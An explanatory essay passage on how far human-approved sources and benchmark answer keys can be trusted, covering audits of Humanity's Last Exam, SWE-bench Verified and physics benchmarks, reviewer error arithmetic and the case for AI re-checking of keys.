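The closest evidence concerns citations in general, not a "verified source" label. In an experiment published in 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues showed people chatbot answers with no citations, one citation or five. People reported more trust in answers with citations, even when the citations were random and irrelevant to the question, which suggests that the mere presence of a source is persuasive. Those who opened the citations trusted the answers less, but this doesn't prove that checking lowered their trust, because people who already had doubts may have been more likely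 to check.

The Pew Research Center examined the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that when Google showed an AI summary, they clicked a link inside it in about 1 per cent of visits. People might have checked just as little without the links, so this doesn't show that the links discouraged checking.

Lawyers have a professional duty to check what these tools produce, but sometimes they don't. The lawyer in *Farris* had only recently adopted CoCounsel and did not sufficiently review its output, according to Reed Smith's *What happens when artificial intelligence meets legal briefs*. Whether Westlaw's reputation made him less careful is unknown. Checking is slow because a lawyer has to open each case, find the relevant passage and confirm that no later court has overruled the case. A tool that displayed the exact passage beside each claim would shorten the first two steps and,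 unlike a label that only reassures, would let the reader compare the claim with its source.

The Open Knowledge Foundation planned to test its pilots with ordinary users next, partly to learn when traceable sources build trust and when they only add friction. A useful version of that test would plant a few errors like the climate factors in the answers, show a government label to some users but not others, and count how many in each group noticed the errors.

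## Expert-approved answer keys and what re-checking found

Researchers who tested legal assistants on 50-state surveys had to mark the answers against an official key with gaps in it, so they marked some correct answers as wrong. Answer keys are also verified sources, because experts approve them. Developers use them to score AI models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some developers also use them in training, with software that rewards a model when its answer matches the key. Where the key is wrong, the software rewards the mistake and penalises the right answer.

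Answer keys are also useful for measuring how often human sign-off is wrong, because researchers have rechecked several well-known sets. Most of the errors they found were already there when the keys were approved, unlike errors in a page that has gone out of date.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI. According to Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) in *Humanity's Last Exam*, specialists from many fields wrote the questions and competed for a share of a prize pool. A question went to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it. One to three experts then reviewed it, but their instructions did not require them to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes.

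The rule that questions had to defeat the models probably let in extra errors, because a model that answers correctly will still "fail" a question whose key is wrong. As an invented example, suppose 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and the models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 95. Nineteen sound questions then go forward along with all five faulty ones, so about 21 per cent of the questions that reach the reviewers have a wrong key. Any contest that selects for questions models get wrong will have this problem to some degree.

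In July 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific papers, reported that published research contradicted about 29 per cent (±3.7 points) of the text-only chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam. FutureHouse combined human review with AI analysis, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, and released a smaller set of questions that passed the check. A conflict with the literature doesn't prove that an answer is wrong, since journals also print false claims, as when bixonimania appeared in a peer-reviewed study.

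The exam's makers then audited samples of 300 questions themselves. Across all subjects, experts disagreed with 15.4 per cent of the answers. In biology, chemistry and health the figure was about 18 per cent, or 25 per cent if one expert's objection was enough. The lower end of FutureHouse's range is also about 25 per cent, so much of the gap between the two estimates may come from how many experts must object before an answer counts as disputed.

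The exam's physics section looks worse. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave the OpenAI model GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions. On 98 of them, none of its attempts matched the key. Physics PhD students reviewed those 98 and attributed 86 of the mismatches to a faulty question or key, four to grading mistakes and only eight to the model.

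One of the 86 asks for the ratio of two quantities of the form 1 − cos θ. The key gives −√2, but a cosine is never more than 1, so neither the quantities nor their ratio can be negative. The right answer is 2 − √2. The author's algebra was correct until the last line, and a reviewer could have noticed the error in well under five minutes.

The rate of 88 per cent applies only to questions already under suspicion. The questions found faulty make up 43 per cent of all 202, and that is a minimum, because nobody reviewed the questions on which the model agreed with the key. Even 43 per cent needs some caution, because the students also counted a question as faulty if it was ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption, and they could see an AI-written preliminary review. Where two students reviewed the same exam question, they disagreed 24 times out of 84, and a third student decided.

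*HLE-Verified* (2026) offers a corrected version of the exam and separately lists the questions that remain in dispute. The exam's makers have issued HLE-Diamond, which Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes as a "refined and updated" set of 1,000 questions. HLE-Diamond now makes up a tenth of Artificial Analysis' overall score for AI models, according to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Nobody appears to have published an independent error rate for HLE-Diamond, so its users are relying on a second approval in place of the first.

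### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark named for the human review of its tasks. Each task gives a model a real problem report from an open-source Python project and asks it to fix the code. Automated tests that the model can't see determine whether the fix passes, so they serve as the answer key. For the 2024 release, OpenAI had professional software developers review 1,699 tasks from an earlier collection, with three people working independently on each, and kept 500.

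OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. OpenAI chose them because its model o3 had not consistently solved them in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The audit found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4 per cent).

This audit again sampled suspicious items. The 82 tasks are 16.4 per cent of the whole set, and the true share could be higher because the audit left out the other 362 tasks. For example, a test that is too lenient would not show up as a failure.

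In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task was to add support for a Python feature, but its tests required a new function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the task description. A reviewer who reads the description and the tests may find both reasonable. The flaw becomes obvious only when someone writes a different fix that works and the tests reject it.

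Some models passed such tests anyway, because the original projects were in their training data. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one task required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning included the detail that the project had introduced it around version 4.1. A model without such knowledge could score at most about 84 per cent. The best published score was already 80.9 per cent, so most of the remaining improvement would reflect memory of the projects.

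OpenAI advised developers to switch to another set, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter picked out 286 of the 731 public tasks and that five engineers reviewed each one. They judged 249 broken. OpenAI put the overall share of broken tasks at about 30 per cent and withdrew its recommendation.

The table lists the main audits and how the checkers chose what to check. It also includes two physics sets written by specialists. Ansari and colleagues' reviewers checked every question in those sets, whether or not a model had failed it.

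| Set | What the checkers looked at | Faulty or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, all subjects | A sample of 300 | 15.4% |
| The same, biology, chemistry and health | A sample of 300 | 18%, or 25% if one objection is enough |
| The same, physics | 98 questions a model kept failing | 88% of those, at least 43% of all 202 |
| CMT-Benchmark (physics of materials) | All 50 questions | 60% |
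| CritPt (research physics) | 56 of 70 questions | 37.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 tasks a model often failed | 59.4% of those, at least 16.4% of all 500 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 286 tasks a filter had flagged | 34% of all 731, by the engineers' count |

The faults vary widely. One CritPt question asks for an energy without stating which of two common conventions to use, and the two give answers that differ by a factor of four. A physicist from the question author's own group would probably know which one was meant, but anyone else, including a model, could use the other and have a correct answer marked wrong. The reviewers could repair nearly all the faulty questions in these two physics sets, usually by adding a missing assumption or correcting the key.

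### How much a review removes

Whether reviewers leave many errors behind depends on three quantities: the share of drafts that are wrong (d), the share of wrong drafts that a reviewer catches (c), and the share of sound drafts that the reviewer rejects by mistake (f). The share of approved items that are wrong is

wrong share = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

If 200 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, a reviewer who catches 70 per cent of the wrong ones lets 60 through. If the same reviewer also rejects 5 per cent of the 800 sound drafts, 760 of those remain. The approved set then has 820 items, 60 of them wrong, so the review has cut the error rate from 20 per cent to 7.3 per cent.

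If a hurried reviewer catches only 30 per cent of the wrong drafts, 140 get through and the share of wrong answers is 15.6 per cent. That is close to the 15.4 per cent that Humanity's Last Exam reported, although other combinations would give the same result.

Extra reviewers, like extra websites, help much less if they share a mistake, such as one they and the author all learned from the same textbook. The last column assumes that half of the wrong drafts contain a shared mistake that no reviewer catches, and that each reviewer independently catches 70 per cent of the rest. In every column, one objection is enough to reject a draft.

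| Reviewers | Careful and independent | Hurried and independent | Careful, but half the errors are shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7.3% | 15.6% | 14.6% |
| Two | 2.4% | 12.0% | 13.1% |
| Three | 0.8% | 9.1% | 13.0% |

When reviewers make the same mistakes, a second reviewer catches few additional errors and a third catches almost none. Each extra reviewer also rejects some good drafts, and three together would reject about 14 per cent of them.

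SWE-bench Verified had three reviewers per task, yet at least 16.4 per cent of the tasks it kept were flawed, more than anywhere in the bottom row. Part of the reason may be that the original tasks were worse, since OpenAI discarded 71 per cent of them. But even if 60 per cent of the originals had been flawed, three careful and independent reviewers would have left only about 4.5 per cent flawed. The reviewers probably tended to miss the same flaws, which are hard to see from reading the tests without trying another solution.

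### When the model was right and the experts were wrong

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, collected from specialists who had worked out the answers themselves. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

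Astra's first score was lower because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. They then went back to the specialists who had supplied the problems. In each case, the specialist found a subtle error in the original solution, and Astra's answer matched the corrected one. Chandra and colleagues don't say how many cases there were. The specialists were working in their own fields, often adapting a calculation they had recently published, so lack of knowledge is an unlikely explanation. Long calculations offer many chances for small mistakes, such as dropping a factor of two.

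This way of finding errors can raise the model's score but hardly ever lower it, because a disagreement between model and key prompts a second look, while an answer on which both are wrong in the same way counts as correct and stays in the set. The bias also affects the physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 47.3 to 78.7 per cent after Ansari and colleagues removed the faulty ones. The method could not have found any errors in the model's favour, though most of the rise is probably deserved, given errors as plain as −√2.

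### Whether AI should re-check human approvals

The case for using AI as a checker is now strong, at least for choosing which answers people should examine. Astra's runs cost about $2.30 per problem, while a specialist can take up to a day on each. The answers it flags would also be more likely to be wrong than those flagged by a weaker model. If a key has 150 wrong answers among 1,000, a model that answers 90 per cent of questions correctly will disagree with the key on those 150 and on another 85 where the key is right. People would then have 235 answers to examine instead of 1,000, and almost two-thirds of them would be real errors. A model that was right only half the time would flag 575 answers, about a quarter of them real errors.

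In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. The two reviews largely agreed on the kinds of flaw, but the agents were more likely to miss tests that were too lenient. The engineers named this as the main problem in 9.4 per cent of tasks, and the agents in 4.1 per cent. The AI review would have left in some bad tasks, but there is little sign that it rejected many good ones.

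The arithmetic above assumes that the model never repeats the key's mistakes. If it does, the argument can become circular. Models learn from the same textbooks and papers as the experts. Most of the agents that Chandra and colleagues tested did about as well without web search as with it, which suggests that they had memorised much of the physics literature. Two weaker agents took formulas from a paper about five-dimensional space and applied them to a four-dimensional problem. GPT-5.6-Sol made a similar mistake on one exam question, copying a minus sign from a paper that had calculated something slightly different. An expert in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, and the model would then confirm the wrong answer.

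If the model makes the same mistake as the key on 75 of the 150 wrong answers, it won't flag them, and 7.5 per cent of the key will still be wrong after people have corrected everything it did flag. Those 75 answers will also look better supported, because both an expert and a model have approved them. The check is even less independent if the model saw the key in training, as with SWE-bench Verified, or if the expert used AI to work out the answer. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of their contributors used AI tools.

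One remedy is to have people re-check a random sample of the answers where the model and the key agree. In this example there are 840 such answers, and carefully checking 100 of them would reveal about nine errors. None of the audits described here reports such a check, although the full reviews of CMT-Benchmark and CritPt did include questions that models had answered correctly.

The order of review also matters. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro formed their own opinion of each task before they saw the AI's analysis. The students who reviewed the exam's physics questions had the AI's preliminary review from the start, which may have drawn some of them towards its conclusion. Asking for the human judgement first requires nothing extra and makes it more independent of the AI's.

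When a model checks an answer key, its agreement is better evidence for a calculation than for a claim drawn from the literature. The model is unlikely to have learned an author's arithmetic slip, such as −√2, from another source, and it can redo the calculation or run a program to test the result. For a claim about what an insect eats or how a drug is absorbed, the model mostly has the same literature as the author, so it may repeat the same mistake. Checking such a claim requires evidence the author did not use, such as the original measurements or the judgment of a specialist who has worked with the insect or drug.
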